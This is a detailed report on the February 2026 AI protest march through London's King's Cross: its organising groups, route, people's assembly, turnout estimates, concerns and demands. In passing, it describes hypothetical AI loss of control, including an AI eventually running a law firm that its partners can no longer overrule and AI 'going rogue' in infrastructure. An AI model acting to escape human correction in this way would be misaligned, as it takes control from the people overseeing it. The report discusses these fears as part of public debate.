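# The coalition at London's February 2026 AI protest: safety, jobs, art and ethics

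## The march and the groups that organised it

On Saturday 28 February 2026 a few hundred people marched through King's Cross, a district of London where several of the largest AI companies have offices. They started outside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and went on to Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Outside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the marchers, "We do not agree on everything." He listed what had brought them there as "safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art, human dignity", and said they had all "arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". PauseAI Global is the international body of a group that wants to halt the building of more powerful AI. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported the speech in its article on the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

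PauseAI's British branch organised the march with Pull the Plug, a campaign only a few months old, and some smaller groups that mostly work on other issues. The groups had little history of working together, and PauseAI and Pull the Plug came from sides of the AI debate that have usually kept apart.

### The two camps

Campaigners and researchers in the AI safety camp worry mainly about catastrophe from future, more powerful AI. They usually mean existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They argue that companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than any person, and that nobody yet has a dependable way to control what such a system would do.

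The AI ethics camp is concerned mainly with harm that people say AI systems are already causing. Examples include automated decisions that discriminate, the unpaid use of writers' and illustrators' work to train AI models, and the power that a few very large companies have gathered.

Many people care about both AI's present harms and the risk of extinction, and the two concerns are compatible. In practice, though, the safety and ethics camps have competed for the attention of the same journalists and politicians. People in the safety camp often regard talk of present harms as a distraction from something far worse, while those in the ethics camp often think that talk of extinction is speculative and flatters AI companies by treating their products as almost all-powerful. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, has described the two camps as historically opposed.

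### The organisers

PauseAI started in 2023 and campaigns for a pause in the development of frontier AI, meaning models more capable than the best that exist at a given time. It says it is active in more than 14 countries. PauseAI Global provides initial funding to national branches and coordinates them, though the American branch runs itself. In Britain, Miller works with a deputy director, Matilda da Rui.

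Only two people attended the British branch's first protest, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. They were Miller and a fellow campaigner, Alistair Stewart, who organised it. By early 2025 the branch had still never drawn 50 people to a protest, and Miller was running it largely alone. It has since done a good deal of lobbying as well. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The branch costs about £100,000 a year to run.

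Pull the Plug appeared at the end of 2025. According to Transformer, its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, the climate group known for civil disobedience. The campaign's own *About Us* attributes its founding to "a small group of ordinary people" and introduces a team of five by first name only. Around the time of the march, some people in the safety camp complained that they could not find out who ran the campaign. Its central demand is for citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would bind the government.

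Pull the Plug rejects the label "anti-AI". The group writes, "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI," and says its name refers to pulling the plug on "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI". Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, a sympathetic report by an activist news outlet, also distinguished opposing AI from opposing its unregulated use by governments and corporations. Others have used the label anyway, perhaps because the group's name suggests it. The theatre critic and columnist Lloyd Evans, who attended the march for the *Spectator*, used it as a matter of course in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026). Even allies used it. Extinction Rebellion's British branch described the day as the country's first "anti-Artificial Intelligence march" in a text that Salleh (2026) passed on to a mailing list in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*.

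The third group, Assemble, campaigns on democracy rather than AI. It wants assemblies of ordinary people to become a permanent part of British politics, with a national "House of the People" at the top and local meetings underneath. At the 2024 general election it backed 26 independent candidates, who won about 60,000 votes between them. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reports that around 100 people came to a three-day sitting of the House of the People in London in July 2025, and that some 1,500 had taken part in local assemblies over two years. Roger Hallam, another co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, recruited for Assemble in *The assembly revolution*, urging readers to join one of its briefing calls and then hold their own assemblies. Assemble's job at the march was to run the discussion at the end.

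Mad Youth Organise campaigned about social media before it turned to AI. Huck's *Activists hack London billboards to call out big tech harm* describes it as a youth-led group within the health campaign Just Treatment, and reports on its spoof advertisements accusing technology companies of profiting from young people's misery. The group opposes banning under-16s from social media and would rather make the companies pay. NSUN, a mental health network, invited the group to speak, and its *Recap Big Tech and mental health with Mad Youth Organise* describes the group's proposal for a 4% "misery tax" to fund mental health services for young people.

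Of the five groups, Blaksox has the least clear role. Real Media listed it among the march's supporters, under the name "Black Sox", and described it as an organisation that works for global equity for Africa and the Global South. The text that Salleh circulated spelled the name "Blaksox" and listed the group as a full member of the organising coalition.

Accounts of the day disagree about who the organisers were. PauseAI (2026) listed itself, Pull the Plug and Assemble in its press release. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, lists Mad Youth Organise instead of Assemble. Only the mailing-list text names all five groups. It seems that PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led, Assemble had a specific task, and the other two lent their names, members and causes. The organisers also claimed the support of Global Action Plan, an environmental group that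 was coordinating demonstrations against data centres around the country that weekend.

### One march under two names

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug ran separate sign-up pages with separate demands, and nobody had to endorse both. PauseAI asked the heads of the AI companies to support a "pause in principle" by stating publicly that they would halt frontier development if every other developer halted too, under independent checks. Pull the Plug, under the title *March Against The Machines*, called on the government to fund citizens' assemblies and carry out their decisions.

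PauseAI and Pull the Plug also ended up advertising the march under different names. When 24 people had signed up through PauseAI, its page was titled "PauseAI x Pull the Plug: March Against the Machines". By the time 92 had signed up, PauseAI had changed the second half to "AI Safety March", though the old name remained in a heading further down. The page had also first promised talks by scientists who understood the technology, but later promised speeches by "people" who did. Pull the Plug used "March Against The Machines" throughout, and its sign-up form didn't mention PauseAI or any other partner. It used the name again for its own march on 5 December 2026.

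Miller had planned the separation. Before the march, he told others in the safety camp that most of them favoured broad coalitions in theory but had misgivings about working with groups that do not emphasise existential risk. He was excited about the protest and had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with. But he had kept the two brands clearly distinct because he wanted PauseAI UK's message to remain on the risks of future AI. He cited the separate sign-up page and the separate demand as examples.

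Miller later explained more fully why the brand matters so much to him. PauseAI UK expects to grow mainly because AI keeps improving and frightens more people, and it wants those people to find a group that is plainly about what frightened them. Miller also sees a constant temptation to water down the message for short-term gain, and he thinks a name that contains the demand offers some protection against that.

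The groups issued one joint statement. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), a regulatory news service's summary from two days after the march, quotes its shared demand for AI "to be made safe, and democratically controlled by the public". The demands then divide between binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. The shared demand is minimal, and probably had to be. It combines the first camp's word, "safe", with the second's, "democratically controlled", without committing either group to the other's programme.

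How the coalition looked therefore depended on which group a person came through. PauseAI announced afterwards that it had held the "largest ever AI safety protest in London", in collaboration with groups working on existing harms. Real Media instead described a new people's movement called Pull the Plug joining forces with PauseAI. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a blog post, described the two as seeming to be equal partners, "at least on the presentation". The blogger had come for Pull the Plug and did not think much of PauseAI.

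### From Pentonville Road to Queen Square

The marchers gathered at noon outside OpenAI's London office on Pentonville Road. PauseAI had promised a legal, nonviolent and family-friendly event and had liaised with the police. A few organisers gave short talks. The host, whom Transformer names only as Lydia, warmed up the crowd before the speakers there and at each later stop.

The marchers then walked downhill in the road towards King's Cross station. Evans, who did not enjoy the march, recorded a number 73 bus crawling along behind them, three lanes of halted traffic near Euston Road, and an ambulance stuck in the jam for some minutes. The crowd turned up York Way. A cyclist with loudspeakers followed at the back, playing Daft Punk, while diners in a burger restaurant stopped eating to watch.

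The march stopped first at Meta, where six security guards in red formed a line across the entrance and the marchers held their rally in front of them. At Google DeepMind, guards told people to move back from the door. The last stop was Google itself. Speakers at the offices came from PauseAI's leadership, universities and other campaigns, and their topics ranged from human extinction to the electricity demand of data centres. Hardly anyone who worked in the buildings can have heard them, because it was a Saturday and, as *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* complains, the offices were shut.

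The march went south from Google to Bloomsbury and ended at the church of St George the Martyr in Queen Square. Pull the Plug had advertised free food and hot drinks there, and people ate a hot vegan meal before they sat down to talk.

### The people's assembly

A people's assembly followed in the church hall. This is different from the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug demands. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts, usually over several days or weekends, and then make recommendations or decisions. Britain has held some, and the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* gives the example of Climate Assembly UK, which six parliamentary committees sponsored in 2020 to recommend ways of reaching the country's 2050 net zero target.

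A people's assembly is made up of whoever is in the room. Climate activists have used the form for years, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *Community Assemblies*, part of a handbook for local organisers, defines a similar kind of assembly as a structured way for a group to discuss issues or make decisions together. The march ended with a people's assembly, which is unsurprising given Lurken's background and Hallam's connection with Assemble. PauseAI's press release called it a "citizens' assembly-style gathering", which obscures the difference between the two kinds of assembly. The people in the hall had spent the afternoon marching against AI companies, so their conclusions could not be taken to represent the public's.

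According to one marcher from the safety camp, people sat in small groups at about a dozen tables. At each table, a facilitator led a conversation about what worried them about AI and what they thought anyone should do about it. Each table then picked one person to report to the whole room, and some spoke for a while because nobody signalled to them to stop. Finally, one person summarised all the reports.

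At this marcher's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. The table's report put extinction first, followed by a long list of other concerns, as did the summary for the whole room. The marcher thought it fair, at least for that table, to give extinction as much weight as all the rest together, but had not volunteered to do the reporting. The method contributed to this result as much as the people did. When someone merges lists from every table, a worry that half the room holds strongly becomes one item among many. Smaller points of agreement are more likely to survive this process. The one thing that everyone at another table could agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp.

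Not everyone in the hall was sure where the results would go. The marcher had the impression that they would go to some level of government. Real Media reported that they would instead go into a strategy for action and for building the movement, which Pull the Plug would promote over the following months.

### How many came, and with whom

Every turnout figure is an estimate because nobody counted the crowd at a gate, and the estimates do not all measure the same thing.

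| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Evans | 100 | the opening rally on Pentonville Road |
| Real Media | around a couple of hundred | people who went round the four offices |
| Salleh, passing on an Extinction Rebellion text | nearly 300 | people outside OpenAI |
| Transformer | 300 | the crowd at its peak |
| PauseAI | more than 300 | people who marched |
| Pull the Plug, as Transformer reported it | 500 | everyone over the whole day, including the assembly |
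| Extinction Rebellion UK | "thousands" | people who marched |

The figure of "thousands" can be set aside because it comes from one volunteer's personal and rather lyrical post. No other account comes close, and a second text under Extinction Rebellion's name gives the number as just under 300. The low figures are easier to accept. Evans was describing the warm-up, and more people may have joined later. MIT Technology Review also reported a couple of hundred, which is hard to tell from 300 inside a moving crowd. The marcher who described the assembly also guessed 300, with a range of 200 to 500.

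Pull the Plug's figure of 500 does not contradict a peak of 300, since some people will have left early and others joined late. The assembly cannot have added many people, because a dozen tables of six would seat about 70, Real Media wrote of "dozens", and most of those attending had presumably already been on the march. About 200 people would therefore have had to join the march for a while but be absent when the crowd was largest. That is possible on a route with four stops, but 300 is the safer figure.

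There is even less evidence for the balance between the two main groups. Miller, reviewing PauseAI UK's year for possible donors, wrote that PauseAI and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers. Another marcher, friendly to PauseAI, guessed three to one in Pull the Plug's favour, based on sign-ups on PauseAI's page and the look of the crowd. That page listed 92 people at one point. If they all came and nobody else signed up there later, they would have made up a little under a third of a crowd of 300, which is closer to the second guess. But some people sign up and stay at home, others come without signing up, and this calculation counts everyone who did not register with PauseAI as a Pull the Plug supporter, when many probably belonged to neither group.

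The placards suggest the opposite. The marcher at the assembly thought about half were in PauseAI's orange and black or carried its messages, a third were Pull the Plug's, and the rest were homemade. But organisers hand out placards, so this may only reflect which group printed more.

PauseAI called the march "the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI", while Transformer made the narrower claim that it was the biggest AI protest yet held in the UK. The word "specifically" excludes strikes and demonstrations, some of them far bigger, in which AI was one grievance among several. With that qualifier, PauseAI's claim was plausible in February 2026. Pull the Plug invited people to the "first-ever AI march in the UK", a weaker claim because PauseAI had been protesting in London for nearly three years. It holds only if those earlier gatherings do not count as marches. The previous record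 was low, as PauseAI's London protest the summer before had attracted a few dozen people.

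## What the marchers feared and what they asked for

Nobody seems to have surveyed the marchers. The best evidence of their fears is the speeches, the placards and a few conversations that reporters and volunteers wrote down. What people said could depend on who was asking. When a passer-by asked an Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer about her biggest fears, she thought first of warfare and surveillance. That seemed a lot to explain to a stranger mid-march, so she began with data centres and the electricity and water they use.

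### Extinction and loss of control

Most of the talk of extinction came from PauseAI. On the sign-up page that Miller and da Rui hosted, PauseAI said that leading AI scientists were warning of human extinction while companies spent trillions of dollars racing to build superhuman intelligence. It argued that hardly anyone wants this race, but nobody wants to drop out of it alone.

Miller put the case more simply in the PauseAI press release, saying that if the companies don't know how to make the technology safe, "a pause is the only sensible option". He also claimed there was a scientific consensus that superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more capable than any person, could have catastrophic consequences. Since this is only a claim about what could happen, a researcher might agree with it and still think that such systems are a long way off, or that a pause is the wrong response.

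Earlier that week, PauseAI had also met Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a standard AI textbook. Summarizing other experts' opinions, Russell said most put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence.

Some marchers made the same case on their placards. One placard read "If you can't steer, don't race." Another had a request that companies not build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, until experts agreed that it wouldn't cause extinction. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a marcher who carried one of PauseAI's placards and joined in with the chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" The marcher expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wouldn't be shocked if companies built it within five years, but otherwise thinks AI will be good for humanity.

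Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, was less sure about the danger. He told Transformer that he doubted whether any model yet had catastrophic capabilities, but the speed of progress had alarmed him. "I'm not a luddite," he said, "but I wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity." His main worry was that an AI would turn him into a paperclip, a reference to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a very powerful AI has the single goal of making paperclips and uses up everything within reach as material, including people, without any malice toward them.

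### Autonomous weapons

Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, spoke early in the day about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person making each decision. The subject was in the news because Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had just declared the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI had replaced it as the provider of AI for the military's classified systems.

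Tavera compared the present to the dawn of nuclear weapons and argued that states "can choose coordination over competition". The comparison suits PauseAI because its main demand also relies on rivals agreeing to hold back and checking on each other. It is less hopeful about timing, since the main nuclear treaties came after several countries had already built the bomb.

Transformer's reporter had expected the Pentagon dispute to come up in every conversation, but the marchers the reporter asked hadn't been following it. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* says one person announced that Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon's demands, when Hegseth had just penalised the company for refusing them. The march had evidently drawn many people who worry about AI but don't keep up with news about the industry.

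### Art and copyright

Three picture-book authors and illustrators attended the protest together. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She told Transformer that people in her field were very concerned because AI was "scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us". Her friend imagined a time when people would no longer be able to make creative work, or no longer have to. They feared a "crushing of creativity" that would affect everyone.

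These complaints are separate and would need separate remedies. If AI companies paid illustrators for the pictures they use to train models, that would deal with the theft. But it would do little for an illustrator whose publisher now generates its pictures, and nothing about the wider loss the friend had in mind.

The complaint about theft is part of a long-running British dispute. Developers train AI models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and many creators say that companies should ask permission and pay. The government had favoured an "opt-out" system, under which developers could train on copyrighted work unless its owner objected. Writers and artists would have had to find out about each use and refuse it. On 18 March 2026, less than three weeks after the march, the government announced that this was no longer its preferred option. Nothing suggests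 that the march influenced the decision.

The government did not choose a replacement. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament, Phelan asked for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, in enough detail for creators to find their own. The petition passed 10,000 signatures in August, enough to require a reply. The government replied that it was still considering what role greater transparency should play, as part of a review of how creators can control their work online. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident the changes would work for creators, AI companies and the wider economy.

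In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, sent the minister for creative industries a letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). She complained that a reorganisation of departments had left it unclear which minister was responsible for the subject, and that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. She also asked when it would launch a consultation on digital replicas, AI imitations of a person's image or voice, which it had originally planned for the summer.

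The courts have not settled the matter either. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but failed in 2025 to persuade the High Court that the company had infringed its copyright in Britain. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, argues that the ruling will leave some of the law unsettled. The government has dropped a plan that many creators disliked, but the picture-book makers have gained no new right to payment or even to information.

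A musician called Andy instead suggested licensing AI itself. He didn't want an outright ban, but thought the authorities should permit only legitimate uses. Several other marchers told Transformer that people mostly used AI for frivolous things, such as making memes, and some feared that it would harm people's ability to think. If they are right, the public would lose very little under a scheme like Andy's.

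It is hard to decide which uses of AI are legitimate. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* remembered a man outside Google praising Merlin, an app that identifies birds by their song. The commenter, a keen birdwatcher, found even this seemingly innocent use of AI deeply offensive, believing that people ought to learn birdsong from their father's old cassettes and from old men in bird hides.

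### Jobs, and where the unions were

The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer heard teachers, artists, programmers and writers worry about their livelihoods. The passer-by who had asked about her fears also asked whether she worried about her son finding work when he grew up. She said young people were more adaptable than adults give them credit for. He then laughed a little and admitted he was worried about his own job. He was a lawyer who used AI every day to draft documents, and he said, "It writes better than me sometimes."

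He gave the most detailed account that day of a fear about jobs, though he wasn't a marcher and hadn't lost anything yet. AI was making his work easier, so he wondered how long anyone would pay him to do it.

The British dispute over jobs is more diffuse than the one over copyright because it does not centre on a single proposal. The government presents AI as a source of work. *Demand Connections Reform* (2026), a paper from the energy regulator Ofgem, said ministers wanted to connect strategically important projects to the electricity grid faster, especially those that would create "high-quality jobs". In May, *King's welcomes senior UK and global leaders at first AI Summit* (2026), from King's College London, described two days of discussion among more than 200 leaders from government, business, trade unions and research. They debated how automation would affect jobs, who was gaining from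 AI and who was being left behind.

In December, Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI*, published on the campaign's website, complained that the government and technology companies had promised more jobs and a growing economy, and that "we've seen none of that". It then listed copyright theft, misinformation and damage to the environment among the harms already visible, but not job losses. In that passage, at least, the campaign was saying that new jobs had failed to arrive, which is a weaker claim than that AI had destroyed old ones.

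Job losses are difficult to attribute to AI. An employer whose sales are falling may blame AI for redundancies it would have made anyway. Another may quietly stop recruiting junior staff because AI can do their work, which leaves no redundancies to count. Employers' announcements can therefore exaggerate the effect of AI in some cases and miss it in others.

No trade union seems to have taken part in the march as an organisation. Fournes had named labour among the marchers' concerns, but no union appears on any of the lists of organising groups, including the longest, which Salleh circulated. None of the speakers whom reporters named represented a union either. Union members may well have come as individuals, and some of the teachers probably belonged to a union.

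The absence matters because a union could have brought members, money and the ability to negotiate with employers over how they introduce AI. Unions' presence at King's shows that they were interested in the subject. Their absence may partly be because Pull the Plug was only a few months old in February, and unions tend to be slow to endorse new campaigns. They may also see less use in a demand to halt the development of future models than in one about how employers use current ones.

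### Electricity and water

The environment was one of the subjects marchers raised most often with Transformer's reporter. According to Real Media, Tom Stoneham, a professor of philosophy at the University of York, told marchers that developers had requested 50 gigawatts for 140 new data centres, compared with the whole country's peak electricity consumption of 45 gigawatts on the coldest day of February.

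Both figures match the paper that Ofgem had published two weeks earlier, which put demand from around 140 data centres at 50 gigawatts and peak demand in Great Britain on 11 February at 45 gigawatts. Demand had been higher earlier in the winter. The *Winter Review and Consultation 2025/26* (2026) from NESO, which runs Great Britain's electricity system, recorded 47.3 gigawatts on 5 January, the highest since March 2018. Stoneham's comparison still holds against that figure.

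The 50 gigawatts is the maximum power that developers had asked for the right to draw from the grid, though Real Media described it as a request for additional energy. Ofgem expected a significant number of projects in the queue to fail because they couldn't get planning permission or funding. Developers reported a final decision to invest in only 71 data centres, which would need about 20 gigawatts, still more than 40% of the winter's peak demand.

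But the queue turned out to be longer than Stoneham said. By July, Ofgem's *Curate* (2026) was counting about 315 data-centre projects requesting a combined 73 gigawatts. Ofgem explained that a place in the queue costs little to get and keep, which encourages speculation. It therefore proposed that large data centres guarantee a fee of roughly £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, which they would lose if they dropped out. For a 100-megawatt data centre, that is £24 million to £71 million. Stoneham's comparison thus understated what developers had asked for, but probably overstated what they will use.

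Real Media also reported a fear that data centres would crowd out renewable energy schemes waiting for a connection. Ofgem has a similar concern about other users of electricity, and warned in February that the surge could delay projects critical to cutting emissions. But it wants to clear the queue so that viable data centres can connect sooner, which the marchers were unlikely to want.

Stoneham may have objected to the source of the power as well as the amount. Real Media's account of his speech also covers the government's plans for more than a dozen small, privately run nuclear reactors, and *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* mentions a speaker who complained about nuclear-powered data centres. Marchers often brought up water, and Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer spoke of how much data centres need for cooling, but nobody seems to have given a figure.

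### Corporate power and children

Rachael Kent, who teaches the digital economy at King's College London, hardly mentioned AI. The year before, she had won a class action against Apple over App Store prices. Real Media put the award at £1.5 billion for 36 million customers, or a little over £40 each on average. Kent told the marchers the case had shown that "even tech monopolies are not above the law".

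Kent also argued that online platforms profit from harm. False health claims, such as anti-vaccine misinformation, attract attention that earns the platforms money, so the software that decides what people see spreads the claims further. She wanted the government to treat digital platforms as information infrastructure. Regulators would then need enough money to audit the platforms' algorithms and the power to demand transparency and impose serious penalties. These algorithms are a kind of AI, but not the kind that PauseAI wants companies to stop developing.

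Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and got a loud "no!" each time. The question about children was especially relevant there because Meta owns Instagram and Facebook. At an earlier protest outside Meta's London headquarters, a young campaigner with Mad Youth Organise had told Big Issue that she belonged to "the guinea pig generation".

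Mad Youth Organise returned to Meta less than two weeks after the march with a billboard that read "The youth mental health crisis - sponsored by Meta". The Independent's *Activists gather at Meta London HQ to protest 'dangerous' social media firms* (2026) reported that the group's 4% "misery tax" would apply to technology companies' UK revenue. Big Issue reported that a levy on big tech "and other complicit industries" could raise £5.2 billion a year, enough to fill the gap in mental health care for young people. A 4% tax would need £130 billion of revenue to raise that much, so the estimate probably assumes a much broader tax than one on social media companies.

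Pull the Plug linked AI to children more directly. A spokesperson said in PauseAI's press release that politicians were giving AI the power to "hurt children, and we didn't get any say in it". The campaign's website later said that AI's effects fall especially hard on women, racialised people and trans people. Pull the Plug treats the harm and the lack of a say as one complaint. Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer heard something similar from marchers who felt AI had appeared in workplaces, schools and public services before anyone asked whether people wanted it.

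### The demands

Only some of these fears came with a specific demand. The last column of the table is partly inference because most of the groups did not define success.

| Who | What they asked for | Of whom | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK | Public support for a pause in principle | Chief executives of AI companies | Statements from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, then the rest |
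| PauseAI UK | Stronger safeguards and a global pause on frontier research | UK government | New legislation and British support for a treaty |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | UK government | The government pays for an assembly and carries out its decisions |
| Assemble | Citizens' assemblies as a means of democratic representation | UK government and Parliament | Assemblies become a permanent part of politics |
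| Mad Youth Organise | A 4% tax on technology companies' UK revenue | UK government | The money reaches young people's mental health services |
| Rachael Kent | Audits of algorithms, transparency and real penalties | UK government | Regulators have the money and power to act |
| Andy, a musician | Licences for legitimate uses of AI only | Nobody in particular | Other uses stop |
| One table at the people's assembly | A way to hide AI buttons | Makers of apps such as WhatsApp | A new setting |

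Blaksox does not seem to have made a separate demand, and the picture-book makers had a grievance rather than a policy.

Nearly everything in the table would require action by the British government. Miller complained that ministers had promised to make AI safety a priority but had produced "no new legislation, not even a consultation". PauseAI's main demand on the day did not require government action, because a chief executive could meet it by making a one-sentence statement.

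Pull the Plug asked the government to carry out the decisions of a citizens' assembly, rather than to adopt particular policies. The campaign would therefore have succeeded even if the assembly's members liked AI more than the campaigners do. Its sign-up form didn't use the word "binding", though the joint statement that MLex summarised did. By December, the campaign was adding that it would set up an assembly itself if the government preferred to listen to industry lobbyists. Such an assembly could publish its conclusions but could not make ministers act on them.

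### The pause in principle

The pause in principle would take effect only if every other developer stopped at the same time and independent auditors monitored each company and country for compliance with an international treaty. Until then, a chief executive who had made the statement could carry on as before.

The conditions are meant to address the usual reason for not stopping, that a company that stops alone hands the lead to its competitors. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds AI models, gave a version of this reason in an interview that Real Media quoted, saying he would certainly slow AI down if he could, "but I can't". If the head of every leading company promised to stop when the others did, none could still blame the others' unwillingness. Governments would also know, before they began to negotiate, that the industry had accepted the idea. PauseAI therefore calls the statements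 a first step towards a treaty.

Such statements would be a small step. A chief executive who thought that the United States and China would never agree to inspections could make the statement without expecting to have to pause. The demand also leaves out details that a treaty would have to settle, such as which models it covered, who the auditors were and how long the pause would last. PauseAI UK says the pause should last until people know how to build powerful AI safely, but the chief executives would not have to agree to that.

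PauseAI stated its demand in different ways. Its sign-up page referred first to the top three AI companies and then to every AI company. At the start of its press release, PauseAI wrote that marchers wanted chief executives to "publicly support a pause in the development of advanced AI", without mentioning the conditions. An executive could easily refuse this version while accepting the conditional one.

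PauseAI believed that it already had the support of one of the three, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. About two years after the group first called for a pause in principle, he told the journalist Emily Chang that he would support one. "So one down, two to go!" the group wrote on its sign-up page. All three men had signed a statement warning of a severe risk from AI, and PauseAI thought that the other two, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, should need only "a bit more pressure".

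Hassabis may have been less emphatic than this suggests. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a marcher's account, quotes him from memory as saying "I think so" and regrets that he did not sound more committed. Real Media went further than PauseAI and reported that he had "announced" his support. A brief reply to an interviewer is weaker than an announcement, although it is still notable from someone in his position. Because Google owns the laboratory he runs, halting its frontier work would presumably also need the agreement of Google's chief executive, whom PauseAI left out of its count.

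## The case for marching together

The groups' stated demands overlapped so little that each group could have held its own march. The organisers had four independent arguments for marching together.

### Agreement from different starting points

Fournes told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that when so many people with such different perspectives say the same thing, "maybe it's time to listen", Transformer reported.

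A sceptic might say that an illustrator wants AI companies to slow down in order to sell pictures, and that a computer scientist wants the same because of too much science fiction. Neither explanation covers both people, so the simplest explanation may be that the companies really are going too fast. The bad relations between the two camps strengthen Fournes's argument, because people who have spent years dismissing each other's worries are unlikely to have copied each other's conclusions.

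Fournes is also a useful witness because his career gave him good reason to say the opposite. According to Real Media, he worked in the AI industry for twelve years and left because of the dangers.

He asked only for a hearing ("Maybe it's time to listen"), which people could grant without accepting that anyone should pause anything.

### Present harms and future ones

Lurken of Pull the Plug denied that the two camps were competing. She told Transformer there were "good points on both sides", and that people could discuss both how AI affects their lives now and "less likely but very serious" possibilities. PauseAI's speakers would not have called extinction less likely, but people can disagree about the odds of a disaster and still want to prevent it.

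Attention, money and parliamentary time are limited, so time that MPs spend on copyright can't go to superintelligence. Lurken's argument is therefore strongest where both harms have the same cause, because one measure then deals with both. Pull the Plug made a connection of this kind on an early version of its website, which survives in an unofficial copy. The group pointed out that the government, army, police and courts already use AI, complained that AI discriminates against women and minorities, and added that experts fear what would happen if AI "goes rogue" once it has become part of essential infrastructure.

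Both fears are about officials handing important work to systems that nobody can properly check. If a minister refuses to let AI decide benefit claims until someone can explain its decisions, the refusal protects claimants from unfair treatment today and leaves one fewer public service that a future AI could disrupt.

Da Rui and Fournes make a similar argument from the safety side in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They warn that the more public infrastructure runs on AI companies' systems, the harder it will be for governments to restrain those companies. A campaigner against biased policing and a campaigner against extinction might therefore object to the same government contract for different reasons.

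### One spectrum of risks

Miller wants PauseAI UK to stay focused on future AI, but he also welcomes people with other worries. He thinks many people will be more motivated by job losses or autonomous weapons than by extinction, because these dangers are already becoming tangible and are easier to imagine. He considers them very important in their own right, and also calls them a stepping stone towards facing the risk of extinction. PauseAI UK presents all these risks as parts of a single spectrum along which society moves as AI becomes more powerful.

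The lawyer who stopped to talk to a marcher was near the start of this spectrum. AI drafted some of his documents, sometimes better than he could. A stronger system might do his whole job, and an even stronger one might run the firm. Eventually the partners might be unable to overrule it, or to understand its decisions well enough to know when they should. At each stage, an AI takes over something that people used to decide or do. Anyone who fears the first stage and believes that AI will keep improving therefore has a reason to fear the last.

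PauseAI has since built a campaign on this idea, titled "AI is not just coming for your job". Da Rui and Fournes describe fears about employment as an accessible way to start a conversation about catastrophe. The French branch held demonstrations in several cities, recruited six partner organisations and collected more than seventy testimonies. Supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers.

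Those results show that worries about work can get people to act, but not that the same people went on to worry about extinction. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's article, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. Some may change their minds later, which the estimate doesn't cover, but the branch evidently has to keep bringing the conversation back to extinction.

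Miller's spectrum also leaves out part of the coalition. His examples, jobs and weapons, do lead towards loss of control as systems improve. Copyright fits less well, because using an illustrator's pictures without payment is equally unfair whether the resulting model is weak or strong. A worry about a reservoir near a data centre also does not become a worry about superintelligence when the data centre grows. The organisers had to rely on their other arguments for those marchers.

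### Numbers

In February 2026 no single concern about AI could draw a large crowd in London. PauseAI had drawn only a few dozen people the previous summer. On its sign-up page for the joint march, PauseAI said the groups were uniting "to make all our voices louder", and that it therefore expected the largest protest yet on the risks of AI. Afterwards, a full-time PauseAI volunteer commenting on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* similarly defended sharing protests: "Number went up. Dilution cost was low."

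Numbers matter because politicians may already agree with a movement and still do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes give the example of Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who supported PauseAI's position at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. A politician in that position needs evidence that acting won't hurt her more than it helps her, rather than another briefing. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress political leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A coalition adds numbers but may weaken unity, and da Rui and Fournes themselves say that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand".

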